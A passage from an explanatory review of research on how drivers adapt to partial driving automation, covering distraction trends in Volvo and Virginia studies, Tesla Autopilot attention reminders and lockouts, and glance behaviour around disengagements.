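These ratios have no confidence intervals because Reagan and colleagues did not test them directly. Still, the ratios suggest that familiarity with the car explains only part of the change in group A and none of it in group B.

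### What the drivers did

The two groups that changed did so differently. In group A, hands-free driving with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5 to 6.2 percent of the time, and the average hands-free spell lengthened from 5 to 11 seconds. Phone manipulation, such as typing, rose from 1.3 to 6.3 percent, and eating, grooming and similar tasks rose from 1.5 to 9.2 percent.

Group B's drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel, but they ate, drank and groomed more over time. These everyday tasks took up 1.1 percent of their time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 24.0 percent in the last two. Over the same period, their use of electronics fell from 6.7 to 1.3 percent of their time with Pilot Assist, so a study that counted only phones and screens would have found that they became more careful.

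To explain the difference, Reagan and colleagues suggest that press coverage of attempts to ban handheld phone use in Massachusetts may have made groups B and C more cautious with their phones. The state's ban, a 2019 law, took effect after the trial. This explanation doesn't fit group C very well, because its drivers took part last and held a phone for 9.0 percent of their driving time, compared with 1.9 percent in group A and 0.8 percent in group B.

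However, group C's drivers manipulated a handheld phone for only 0.5 percent of their driving time. With Pilot Assist on, they used electronics about a quarter of the time, but phone manipulation stayed below 1 percent. So the roughly one third of the time they spent on visual-manual tasks probably consisted largely of holding phones. Holding a phone occupies a hand, which matters if the driver suddenly has to steer, but these drivers weren't necessarily looking away for a third of the drive.

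Hands-free driving is also hard to code. One driver in group C sometimes steered with a leg at more than 55 mph, even with lane centering off. The coders counted this as steering, but dark clothes against a dark interior made it difficult to see in some of the video. The same driver accounted for 87 percent of group C's hands-free driving with ACC in the last two weeks, and in a group of nine, one unusual driver can create an apparent trend.

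With ACC alone, the overall changes were much smaller. The share of time on visual-manual tasks went from 7.6 to 9.8 percent in group A, from 14.7 to 16.3 percent in group B and from 18.7 to 17.9 percent in group C. Everyday tasks such as eating became more common with ACC in all three groups, but the increases were smaller than those with Pilot Assist in groups A and B. This fits the evidence from the Virginia owners, whose glances changed significantly only when the car controlled both speed and steering.

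### Why was group C distracted from the start?

Unlike the other groups, Group C did not start with two cautious weeks. Several things had changed by the time its drivers took part, and any of these changes could explain the difference.

The first possible explanation is that the software changed. After the June 2017 update, a researcher who knew the cars well drove them again on a familiar route of about 60 miles and found that Pilot Assist kept steering in places where it used to disengage, such as tunnels, sharp curves and exits without lane lines. The July 2018 update strengthened the attention reminder. Previously, the car had shown a steering wheel icon and a message telling the driver to steer. The new version showed two hands on a wheel, which turned from amber to red, and added repeated warning sounds before the system switched off. According to Volvo, the updates also let drivers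 steer more themselves without interrupting the lane centering.

The first update probably doesn't explain the early distraction by itself. It made steering more reliable, which gives drivers less reason to watch the car, but group B also had this update and its drivers started out cautiously. The second update should have discouraged hands-free driving, and group C's drivers did take their hands off the wheel for only about four seconds at a time. But the reminder responded only to steering force, so it did nothing to discourage drivers from steering with one hand and holding a phone in the other.

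The training was different too. For groups A and B, the researchers relied largely on Volvo's scripts, which emphasized where the system works and what its limits are. Group C heard more about the benefits, and a researcher demonstrated the automation before the participant tried it. People who have just heard about a system's benefits might relax sooner.

Group C used the automation much more than the other two groups. For this group, the researchers had changed the recruitment criteria to require at least 100 miles of highway commuting a week. The analyzed driving with Pilot Assist came to 25.9 hours in group C, compared with 2.6 hours in group A and 3.0 hours in group B, or almost three hours per driver in group C and less than 20 minutes per driver in the other two.

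In their first two weeks, group C's drivers each used Pilot Assist for about two hours, several times as much as drivers in the other groups did in the entire month. If habits depend on hours of use, group C may have gone through a cautious stage in the first few days that a two-week average would hide. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, the published version of the follow-up, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) favor a similar explanation, that driving a lot on the roads where the system performs well may have led to distraction sooner.

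This is plausible, but it makes groups A and B harder to understand. Their drivers averaged only about 10 to 15 minutes of analyzed Pilot Assist driving in the first two weeks. They will have used it for longer, since the analysis left out ordinary roads and poor video, but that is still very little time to develop a habit of trusting the car. The trial can't separate the effect of hours of use from the effects of software, training or the personalities of nine commuters. Reagan told IIHS that the team "couldn't say for sure" that the software caused the differences.

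### How much driving the result depends on

The reversal in groups A and B is based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group A contributed 1.0 hour with Pilot Assist, and the ten in group B contributed 0.6 hours, or about 36 minutes. The 24.7 percent of that time that group B spent on visual-manual tasks is therefore about nine minutes.

In that period, group B's spells of eating, grooming and similar tasks had a published mean duration of 22 seconds, with a standard deviation of 59 seconds. At that average, those minutes amount to only about 23 spells. At least one must have been very long for the standard deviation to be almost three times the mean. For example, 22 spells of ten seconds and one of five minutes would reproduce both figures almost exactly, and the five-minute spell would account for more than half of group B's total. Other combinations are possible,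 but in any that fit, a few long spells would have a large influence on the total.

Some estimates of change over time are very uncertain. The odds that a group A driver was manipulating a phone with Pilot Assist were an estimated 6.6 times as high in the last two weeks as in the first two, but the confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1,065. Group A's visual-manual tasks overall increased from 5.7 to 18.8 percent, which was not quite statistically significant (confidence interval for the odds ratio: 0.96 to 11.2). The evidence of change is stronger for some specific behaviors, such as hands-free driving in group A (2.7 to 33) and everyday tasks in group B (7 to 78).

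Another problem, which more hours from the same people wouldn't necessarily solve, is that all three groups used Pilot Assist less in the second half of the trial. In group B, use fell by three quarters. If the cautious drivers gave up on the system, the remaining hours came from people who had been relaxed about it all along, and the average would rise even if no one's behavior changed.

In a hypothetical example, two drivers use Pilot Assist. One always spends 4 percent of that time on visual-manual tasks, and the other always spends 20 percent.

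| | Cautious driver | Relaxed driver | Combined share of time on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–2 | 1.4 hours at 4% | 0.2 hours at 20% | 6.0% |
| Weeks 3–4 | 0.1 hours at 4% | 0.9 hours at 20% | 18.4% |

These totals are close to group A's real figures, with the same hours of driving. Reagan and colleagues recognize part of the problem, writing that drivers who tried the automation cautiously and then decided against it probably increased the differences in the 2021 study. Their regression allows for repeated observations of the same driver, but unlike a mixed-effects model it doesn't give each driver a separate baseline, so it may not remove this effect. Comparing only drivers who used Pilot Assist substantially in both halves would be more convincing, though the sample is so small that few might remain.

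Drivers in two groups recruited at different times changed in the same direction, which is some evidence for the pattern. Group B was a new sample, but group A in the follow-up is the 2021 sample analyzed again, so the change during the month has been observed in only two groups. It did not appear in a third group.

### Owners and newcomers in Virginia

The Virginia data contain far more driving with the automation on, but the experienced and inexperienced drivers are different people. The owners Dunn and colleagues studied averaged 50 hours each with speed and steering automation both on, over about a year, while the borrowers averaged just under 10 hours in four weeks.

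| | Owners, automation on | Owners, automation off | Borrowers, automation on | Borrowers, automation off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time looking at things unrelated to driving | 10.7% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Clips with any secondary task | 58% | 47% | 60% | 69% |
| Clips with speeding, 10 mph or more over the limit | 11% | 17.5% | 19% | 16% |

The first row supports the idea that drivers become more distracted with experience. With the automation on, owners spent almost twice as much of their time as borrowers looking at things unrelated to driving. The second row is less clear, because secondary tasks were about equally common in both groups with the automation on, and the groups differed mainly when it was off. The borrowers' clips were also longer, which raises their figures.

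Dunn and colleagues explain the contrast by dividing use into three phases. In the novelty phase, drivers are still testing the system and may not trust it. In the second, they understand how it works and may start to rely on it too much. In the third, they use it often and have little to do, which can lead to drowsiness or inattention. The researchers assume that the novelty phase lasts at least several weeks, so the borrowers would have been in it throughout.

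The model is a reasonable description of what may happen, but the researchers developed it to explain these same results, so the results can't also serve as a test of it. The difference between the groups could also reflect their different training, or the owners having chosen their cars. The cars differed too. Among the owners, drivers of Teslas, which had true lane centering, took a larger share of long glances at things unrelated to driving than the sample as a whole (9.3 percent, compared with 6.7 percent).

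The Volvo trial also casts doubt on the timing. If the novelty phase takes several weeks, groups A and B should not have changed within a month, and group C should have started out cautiously. Differences in hours of use don't explain why the two trials disagree either. The Virginia borrowers used the automation for more than three times as many hours as were analyzed for group C, yet over the month they looked at unrelated things less with it on than off. That monthly average could hide a late increase, just as a monthly average would have in groups A and B.

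Comparing owners with each other avoids some of these problems. Five of the 30 owners had owned their cars for less than three months when they joined the study. When Dunn and colleagues left them out, the remaining owners had about twice the odds of doing a visual, manual or visual-manual task with the automation on as with it off, compared with 1.8 times for the full group. An increase is what one would expect if newer owners were more careful, but this one is very small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate.

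### What drivers get better at

Speeding was less of a problem among the more experienced users. The last row of the table shows that owners were significantly less likely to be speeding with the automation on, while borrowers were significantly more likely to be. Dunn and colleagues suggest that some borrowers expected the car to slow down by itself when the speed limit changed, and did not realize that they had to lower the set speed. Owners had a year to notice that they needed to do this.

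Experience with partial automation may also help drivers notice their surroundings. In *Bears in Our Midst*, an on-road experiment, 31 volunteers drove a 2019 Mercedes-Benz C300 while a vehicle with an oversized pink teddy bear on its back passed them. The researchers assessed the drivers' awareness of events on the road using surveys and video of their eyes. Drivers new to partial automation were less aware with it than without it, while those already familiar with such systems were more aware with it.

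The bear study was a single staged drive, so it doesn't show how the same people behave on their hundredth trip to work. People who volunteer to drive with researchers watching may also behave better than usual. But the study makes it less certain that drivers simply become less attentive with use. A newcomer may be so busy working out what the car is doing that they miss the bear, while an experienced user has attention to spare and may direct it to the road or to a phone. Time on secondary tasks measures the phone use but not the newcomer's preoccupation with the car.

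Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, combined four naturalistic data sets: one with drivers new to partial automation, two with experienced users and one from cars without automation. Drivers performed secondary tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, with the automation on than with it available but off. Drivers without experience of partial automation took longer over tasks at the center screen or instrument panel than experienced users did. Some of the apparent distraction in the first weeks may therefore come from drivers searching for the right button, which should decrease with practice.

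### Beyond the first month

Hours with the system on measure experience better than calendar weeks do, because one person may use the automation for two hours in a fortnight and another for ten minutes. Klauer and Fincannon describe a Virginia Tech study of adaptation that draws on two naturalistic data sets, one covering drivers' first four weeks with partial automation. The study divides use into three phases: under three hours, three to eight hours, and more than eight hours. High-risk secondary tasks increased significantly across these phases, but only while the automation was on.

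That restriction suggests that drivers were not only getting used to the car or the cameras, because they should then have taken up more of these tasks in manual driving as well. The result also offers some support for the idea that group C passed quickly through a cautious stage, since nine people who average two hours in two weeks will include some who are well past their third hour. The long phase may still contain more owners than the early one, in which case some of the increase would reflect a different mix of drivers.

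Some recordings follow people for longer. MIT AgeLab's *What real-world driving reveals about people and automation* (2026) describes more than a decade of naturalistic research on how drivers use and adapt to new systems. Studying habit requires following the same person over time, though, and a ten-year program can still follow each borrower for only a month, as the Volvo trial did.

By that measure, the most promising project is a newer collaboration between the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety and Virginia Tech. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan to analyze more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The cars are more recent than those in the early studies, and some have better driver monitoring. The researchers also intend to examine whether people switch the automation on because they plan to do something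 distracting, which could also explain an increase in distraction over the months.

Eighteen months of recordings should be enough to show whether the increase levels off, which a four-week trial can't do. But if owners have already driven with the automation for some months when they enroll, the recordings will start after the period in which groups A and B changed, and may not show how the increase begins.

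## How do drivers adapt to attention reminders?

As drivers get used to the automation, they also learn how the car monitors them and how long they have before a warning. Mueller and colleagues studied this in 14 people with no experience of partial automation, who each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Twelve were men, and ages ranged from 25 to 58. They had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention reminders, about one every three miles.

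### From a silent icon to a lockout

At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers only through a steering sensor. If the sensor detected no turning force for a while, the car gave attention reminders in up to four stages. The visual part of each stage appeared on the central touchscreen.

| Stage | On the screen | Sound | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small icon of gray hands on a wheel, a message to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | None | None |
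| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
| 3 | As in stage 2, with the light flashing faster still | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | Large red hands in the center, a message that automatic steering is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | The car slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot |

Stage 1 lasted up to about 15 seconds and stage 2 up to about 10, but the timing depended on what the driver was doing and what was happening on the road. Stage 4 followed stage 3 so quickly that no sequence ended at stage 3. In three cases, the car went straight from the silent icon to the slowdown.

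Designers often begin with a mild signal to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving or braking, but a driver who isn't looking at the touchscreen can easily miss a silent icon.

European rules set out a similar sequence. According to *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*, UN Regulation 79 required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a sound or vibration 15 seconds later. The automation had to switch off after another 30 seconds. That leaves 45 seconds between the first warning and the switch-off, compared with 38 seconds for the longest escalated sequence in the Model 3s.

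### More reminders, but fewer that escalated

Over the month, reminders that ended at stage 1 became more frequent, while those that escalated to a later stage became rarer.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Number of escalated reminders | 38 | 17 | 8 | 9 |
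| Number of lockouts | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26 percent (confidence interval 15 to 38), while the rate of escalated reminders fell by 64 percent (23 to 83). At 60 mph, a driver would have seen a first-stage reminder about every four minutes in week 1 and about every three in week 4. The share of reminders that escalated fell from one in 22 to one in 124.

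The rates in the table are a model's estimates for a typical driver. The whole sample had 72 escalated reminders, or 5.9 per 1,000 miles, which is higher than the estimated rate for any single week. This suggests that a few drivers had far more escalated reminders than the rest. The total number of reminders per driver also varied greatly, with a mean of 276 and a standard deviation of 381.

First-stage reminders also became shorter, falling from an estimated 3.45 seconds in week 1 to about 3 seconds in each later week. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Mueller and colleagues write that people "learned to respond quicker to alerts". But when both hands were off the wheel at the start of a reminder, drivers took about as long to put one back in week 4 (2.81 seconds) as in week 1 (2.77 seconds).

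These findings are compatible because drivers could have become quicker at turning the wheel enough to end a reminder without becoming quicker at reaching for it. A reminder normally ends when the car registers a response, such as turning force, not when a hand touches the wheel. The reaction times also leave out every reminder that started with a hand already on the wheel.

### When a hand is already on the wheel

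In 52 percent of the first-stage reminders for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel. These drivers were following the hands-on rule but not moving the wheel enough to prevent the reminder. A basic weakness of this kind of monitoring is that the better the car steers, the less reason a driver has to apply force to the wheel.

In more serious cases, too, drivers had a hand on the wheel just before 31 of the 46 escalated sequences with usable video. Their hands were also on the wheel at the start of eight of the nine lockout sequences that could be checked, so a lockout doesn't prove that the driver had let go. Drivers with a hand on the wheel were not necessarily paying attention, however. Around escalated reminders, drivers spent about half their time on tasks unrelated to driving.

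The share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80 percent in week 1 to 43 percent in week 4. Combining these percentages with the weekly rates gives a rough breakdown of the overall increase:

| First-stage reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hand on the wheel | about 210 | about 142 |
| Both hands off the wheel | about 52 | about 189 |

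The 26 percent increase combines two larger, opposite changes. Reminders to drivers who had a hand on the wheel fell by about a third, perhaps because drivers learned how much force the sensor could detect. Reminders to drivers with both hands off more than tripled. This breakdown is approximate, because it applies simple percentages to modeled rates and drivers' hands weren't visible in every video. But the rise in hands-off reminders is large enough that the overall rate probably understates how much more often drivers let go of the wheel.

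### What drivers did around a reminder

Mueller and colleagues also coded what drivers did during each reminder and in the ten seconds before and after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from week 1 to week 4. The share they spent on tasks unrelated to driving rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent looking away from the road.

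The study classified glances mainly down or over the shoulder as off-road and glances at the mirrors as on-road. It counted glances at the touchscreen separately, and these fell by 8 points. The share of time drivers spent looking at the road and mirrors must therefore have stayed about the same, unless glances in a small "other" category changed a lot. Drivers mostly replaced looks at the screen with looks elsewhere in the car. This could be harmful, because some looks at the screen are part of supervising Autopilot.

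These percentages cover only the periods around reminders. In week 1, most reminders came when drivers had a hand on the wheel, but by week 4 most came when drivers had both hands off. If people use their phones more when driving hands-free, phone use around reminders would be higher in week 4 even if hands-on and hands-free phone use had each stayed the same. The 9-point increase in other tasks is therefore not an estimate of how much more distracted drivers became overall.

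First-stage reminders had a modest immediate effect. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 48 percent of the time in the ten seconds before a reminder and 35 percent in the ten seconds after. They spent 26 percent of the time on unrelated tasks before it and 23 percent after, so most carried on with what they were doing. Escalated reminders also made no clear difference to the time spent on unrelated tasks, which was 49 percent before and 47 percent after.

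The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road and mirrors 77 percent of the time before a first-stage reminder but 56 percent during it, while the share of time they looked at the touchscreen rose from 12 to 32 percent. Over an average three-second reminder, they spent about 0.6 seconds longer looking at the screen. This is brief, but more than half of the drivers whose eyes were drawn to the screen already had a hand on the wheel.

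Drivers took both hands off the wheel within ten seconds after a reminder ended in 37 percent of cases, on average after 1.6 seconds. They did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in week 4 than in week 1 (confidence interval 0.5 to 1.6 seconds). This is the clearest sign that some drivers had come to treat the reminder as a brief interruption.

### The sixteen lockouts

Four of the 14 drivers had a total of 16 lockouts. One driver had 12, another had two, and the other two had one each. Mueller and colleagues had expected few lockouts, if any.

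Three of these four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, after five of the 16 lockouts. In two cases they tried within two seconds, and in the other three they waited about two to five minutes. They may have missed the message on the screen or not understood that the lockout lasted for the rest of the drive. Mueller and colleagues conclude that slowing the car may work less well for some people if the system doesn't also lock them out. Without the lockout, two of these drivers would have had Autopilot back almost immediately.

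Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that lockouts deter serious misuse, even among people prone to it. They may be right, but one driver accounted for three quarters of the lockouts, so the decline could largely reflect a change in that driver's behavior. Ten of the 14 drivers never had a lockout, so the study provides little evidence of how an ordinary driver would respond to one.

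The more general result about escalation is based on somewhat more data, but still only 30 escalations among 2,485 reminders. In a model of these reminders, the odds of escalation fell by 36 percent with each week of the study. They were 15 percent lower for every extra 10 percentage points of time that a driver had both hands on the wheel, and 9 percent higher for every extra 10 points spent on unrelated tasks. A driver who spent 60 percent of the time on such tasks would have about one and a half times the odds of one who spent 10 percent. Where drivers looked had no significant effect on escalation, as one would expect with a system that monitored only the steering wheel.

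### Do reminders teach attention or timing?

In the study, drivers let far fewer warnings escalate after the first week, and almost no one had a lockout by the end. This may mean that reminders train people to drive more safely. The study's lead author, Alexandra Mueller, told IIHS that escalating reminders are very effective at changing behavior, but that better safeguards are needed to make sure drivers actually become more attentive.

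IIHS president David Harkey said that if a car teaches people that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do that. On this view, drivers learned from the reminders how long they could look away or let go of the wheel before anything unpleasant happened.

Drivers seem able to learn quickly when reminders will start. Mueller and colleagues cite Atwood, Guo and Blanco (2019), *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles*, for the finding that drivers can develop an internal timer for reminders after fairly brief exposure. Mueller and colleagues therefore predicted that drivers would let their attention lapse more often but for shorter periods, producing more first-stage reminders and fewer escalated ones, and their results matched this prediction.

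Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed about 600 owners in 2021, including 202 who regularly used Autopilot. Most found reminders and lockouts helpful and felt safer with them, but some found them annoying. Regular users tended to find reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much more so. A sequence that starts mild and ends severe therefore gives them a strong incentive to respond before it escalates, but little incentive to avoid the first stage.

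The rise in first-stage reminders, especially the increase among drivers with both hands off, is hard to explain if drivers were simply becoming more attentive. But learning the timing of the reminders could still have some safety value. Long glances away from the road appear to be more dangerous than short ones, so drivers who looked away more often but never for long might be safer than those who occasionally looked away for ten seconds.

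Mueller and colleagues describe the later weeks as having "more frequent, but briefer periods" of inattention. Their study can't show whether this happened, because they reported the share of time drivers spent looking away, not the length of individual glances. Shorter reminders and fewer escalations show that drivers responded to the car in time, but not that their glances at their phones got shorter. IIHS adds that brief lapses can become so frequent that the moments of attention between them have little value.

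The study also had no comparison group that drove without reminders. In the Volvo trial, two groups became much more distracted within a month, so the Tesla drivers might have changed even more if the car had never warned them.

### What happens without reminders

An earlier test-track experiment did include such a group. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*, had 56 people drive a prototype with partial automation for three one-hour sessions. An experimenter in the car asked them to do distracting tasks, such as sending an email. One group got a prompt after two seconds without monitoring the road, another after seven seconds, and a third got none. The prompts began with a visual signal, then added a vibrating seat after five seconds and a sound after five more.

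The seven-second prompts made drivers more attentive after each prompt, and the effect lasted across the sessions. The two-second prompts did not raise attention after each prompt, probably because they came before drivers had become very inattentive, but drivers in that group were the most attentive over the experiment as a whole. Because reminders can keep attention high without visibly raising it each time, measuring attention just after a reminder, as much of the Tesla analysis does, can miss part of their effect.

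The experimenter also made the car drift out of its lane unexpectedly. Without an alert, 23 of 49 participants did not take control until the experimenter told them to, compared with one of 54 when there was an alert. The prompts also seem to have helped drivers notice the drift by themselves. In *The Effects of a Driver Monitoring System on Drivers’ Trust*, which also reports on 56 drivers at a test track, Vasquez (2015) found that drivers who got prompts after seven seconds were five times as likely to react to an unannounced drift as those who never got any.

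This is stronger evidence than the Tesla study that reminders improve supervision, because it includes a comparison group and a real failure of the automation. But each group had only about 19 people, they did the distracting tasks on request, and three hours is a short time to learn how a system behaves. The prompts also depended on whether drivers were monitoring the road. As with the Tesla, a driver could use up the seven seconds before a prompt, but couldn't satisfy the system by keeping a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone.

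Reminders may also fail with the drivers who need them most. AlphaGalileo's *How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* describes a study in which prompts generally got drivers to pay attention to their surroundings and take over when necessary, but had little or no effect on deeply distracted drivers. Some of Blanco and colleagues' participants also ignored the visual signal and reacted only when the seat vibrated.

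Mueller and colleagues suggest that cars should start reminders earlier and escalate them faster, which would leave drivers less time for other tasks. A car could also count the reminders a driver has triggered on a trip. Someone who has waited until the last moment to respond to twenty reminders would then get a stronger warning than someone who has done so once. No one has yet tested this idea on the Tesla drivers' data. It would also penalize drivers who were following the rules if the car's sensor often failed to detect a hand resting on the wheel.

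### What has changed since the study

The cars in the study ran software from 2021 and 2022. They had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not use it to monitor attention. According to the owner survey, certain other Tesla models had used camera monitoring since 2021.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars over Autopilot and sent them a software update with more warnings for drivers. CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that the US regulator later found drivers had to opt in to some of these changes and could reverse them. A driver who wanted fewer interruptions could therefore leave some of them off.

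Newer Teslas monitor and warn drivers differently, so the rates from 2021 and 2022 are a poor guide to how often their drivers would trigger a reminder. The upward trend is more likely to hold in other cars, because it also appeared in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. In that study, drivers of Tesla, Nissan, Volvo and Cadillac cars who received warnings got them more often as the weeks went by (*p* = 0.002). The Cadillacs monitored the driver's eyes, and the other makes monitored force on the steering wheel. The analysis pooled all four makes, so it doesn't show whether the increase was the same with both kinds of monitoring.

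It is also unclear how long the increase continues. In the Model 3s, the rate of first-stage reminders hardly changed between weeks 3 and 4, which could be chance or a sign that drivers' habits were settling. Mueller and colleagues note that MIT's researchers are following Tesla owners in their own cars for longer periods to find out.

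## What do eyes and hands do when the automation switches on or off?

Partial automation can switch off because of a lockout, because the driver turns it off, or because the car reaches the limits of what it can handle. Researchers at MIT have coded where drivers looked and what they did with their hands in the seconds before and after such changes. The driver, the car and usually the road stay the same over those seconds, so a sudden change in behavior is probably related to the automation.

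### Switching Autopilot on

A common explanation of inattention is that it builds up while the automation is running, as it did for people keeping watch in Mackworth's experiments. If so, drivers should watch the road about as closely just after switching the system on as just before, then look away more and more. Alberto Morando and three MIT colleagues tested this in *Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021). They recorded 16 Tesla owners on highways in free-flowing traffic and coded the drivers' behavior as they switched Autopilot on, during steady use, and as they switched it off.

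As soon as drivers switched Autopilot on, glances downward or at the center stack (the dashboard's central screen and controls) rose above 18 percent, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. The second figure is presumably in percentage points, because people seldom drive manually with both hands off the wheel. Drivers continued this behavior until just before they switched Autopilot off.

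How long Autopilot had been running is therefore unlikely to be the main reason these owners looked away. But the sudden drop in attention may be a habit that the 16 drivers learned over weeks or months of owning their cars. In the Volvo trial, two groups of newcomers were at first no more distracted with Pilot Assist on than in manual driving. If someone had coded the moment when they switched it on, there might have been no drop.

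Drivers' behavior would also change immediately if they switched Autopilot on because they wanted to do something else. Short tasks are an unlikely explanation, because a driver who only wanted to answer a message would presumably look back at the road after sending it, and these drivers' behavior didn't recover. But some drivers may have had a longer activity in mind.

Hand movements are harder to interpret than eye movements. Autopilot starts steering just as drivers let go, so even someone watching the road closely might take their hands off the wheel.

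### Switching Autopilot off

Owners looked away from the road less after they switched Autopilot off. In *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2020) found that off-road glances fell from 36 percent with Autopilot on to 24 percent after the switch to manual driving. In 33 percent of these events, the driver had no hands on the wheel before the switch, although Autopilot required them.

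Neither percentage is a good estimate of how people drive the rest of the time. The 16 owners changed their behavior as they approached a disengagement, so Autopilot users probably look more attentive in the seconds before one than they usually are. The seconds afterward may also be unusual, because drivers often switch the automation off to do something that needs their eyes on the road.

A much larger collection of recordings gives an idea of how often that happens. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, gathered 16,446 clips of disengagements from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. The clips come from cars running openpilot, software that can either drive the car or simply record while the factory system does. Reviewers and automatic rules sorted the clips by what was happening on the road:

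| What happened around the disengagement | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The driver turned | 4,192 | 25% |
| The driver stopped for a light or stop sign | 3,090 | 19% |
| The driver changed lanes or merged | 2,581 | 16% |
| The driver stayed in the lane or kept following a car | 6,329 | 38% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

So about 60 percent of the disengagements coincided with a maneuver the driver had probably planned. The classification is approximate because a second labeling of 325 clips matched the first only 79 percent of the time. The recordings also include city streets, so turns and traffic lights would be less common among the MIT team's highway events.

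In *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), MIT researchers analyzed 98 trips by two drivers over three years and found that even slight steering movements and speed changes led to Autopilot disengaging. This partly reflects how such systems work, because drivers can switch them off by turning the wheel or braking.

Drivers often begin to take over slightly before the automation switches off. Among takeovers in which drivers stayed on course and either braked or steered, Wang and Zhou found that 65.6 percent of drivers had started to act before the system switched off. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, but drivers must have decided to act even earlier. Some of the behavior observed "before" a disengagement is therefore already preparation for it.

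### A model of where drivers look next

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) used 290 non-emergency, driver-initiated disengagements on highways to build a model that generates realistic sequences of glances. Such a model can serve as a reference for safety assessments, but estimating crash risk from glances requires further assumptions.

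The model has two parts, one for how long each glance lasts and one for where the driver looks next. Both are Bayesian generalized linear mixed models.

"Mixed" means each driver has their own baseline, as Anna and Ben did in the example about phones. "Generalized" means the outcome doesn't have to follow a bell curve. That suits glance lengths, which are mostly short, and the next place a driver looks, which is one of a few options rather than a number. "Bayesian" means the researchers start with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and use the data to narrow it down. They end up with a spread of values instead of one best estimate, so a simulation can reflect the researchers' uncertainty.

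A simple equation for the first part would be

log(glance length) = *a*(place) + *b*(place) × (Autopilot on) + *u*(driver) + *e*

where *a* is the typical level for the place the driver is looking at, *b* is the change that goes with Autopilot, *u* is the driver's own tendency toward long or short glances, and *e* is the variation from one glance to the next. The second part would have similar equations for the probability of each next place.

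Morando, Victor and Dozza, in *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, had applied the same kind of model to eye-tracking data on drivers whose gaze goes back and forth between the road and something else. In outline, simulating glances from a model like this works as follows:

1. Start with a driver looking at the road with Autopilot on.
2. Draw a random length for that glance from the distribution for glances at the road with Autopilot on.
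3. When the glance is over, draw the next place at random, using the probabilities for a driver who has just been looking at the road.
4. Repeat these steps, and change to the values for manual driving when the simulated driver switches Autopilot off.
5. Run the simulation many times and compare the results with the recorded glances.

Separating the two parts makes it possible to see why drivers look away more. The following numbers are invented, and every off-road glance returns to the road:

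| | Autopilot on | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glance at the road | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Chance that the next glance is at a mirror or the instruments | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that it is down or at the center stack | 70% | 40% |
| Mean glance at a mirror or the instruments | 0.7 s | 0.7 s |
| Mean glance down or at the center stack | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| Resulting share of time off-road | 30% | 21% |

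With Autopilot on, the average glance away lasts 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.26 seconds, so the driver looks away for 1.26 of every 4.26 seconds, or about 30 percent of the time. The share would have been 25 percent if only the length of the glances had changed, and 23 percent if only their destination had changed. A single figure for time spent looking away from the road would not show that this driver takes longer glances at the screen and checks the mirrors less.

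Morando and colleagues found a similar pattern in real drivers. Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving, and driving-related ones, such as mirror checks, were less frequent. Glances down or at the center stack were the most frequent and the longest, and 22 percent of them lasted more than two seconds.

That 22 percent can't be compared with the 4.4 percent for the Virginia owners, which also covers quick looks at mirrors and instruments.

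Glances at the road lasted about as long with Autopilot on as off, so drivers did not make up for looking away by watching the road for longer at a time in between. As a rough calculation, if the 2020 percentages are shares of time and glances at the road stay the same length, each spell away from the road must be almost 80 percent longer for off-road time to be 36 percent rather than 24 (0.36 ÷ 0.64 is 1.78 times 0.24 ÷ 0.76). A spell can contain several glances in a row, so individual glances need not have lengthened that much.

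The model reproduced the recorded glance pattern across drivers, which suggests that its two parts capture most of what shapes those glances. Predicting the glances of drivers who were not in the data would be a harder test. The model is also limited by its data, which cover the seconds around a disengagement rather than the long stretches between disengagements.

### When Super Cruise switches itself off

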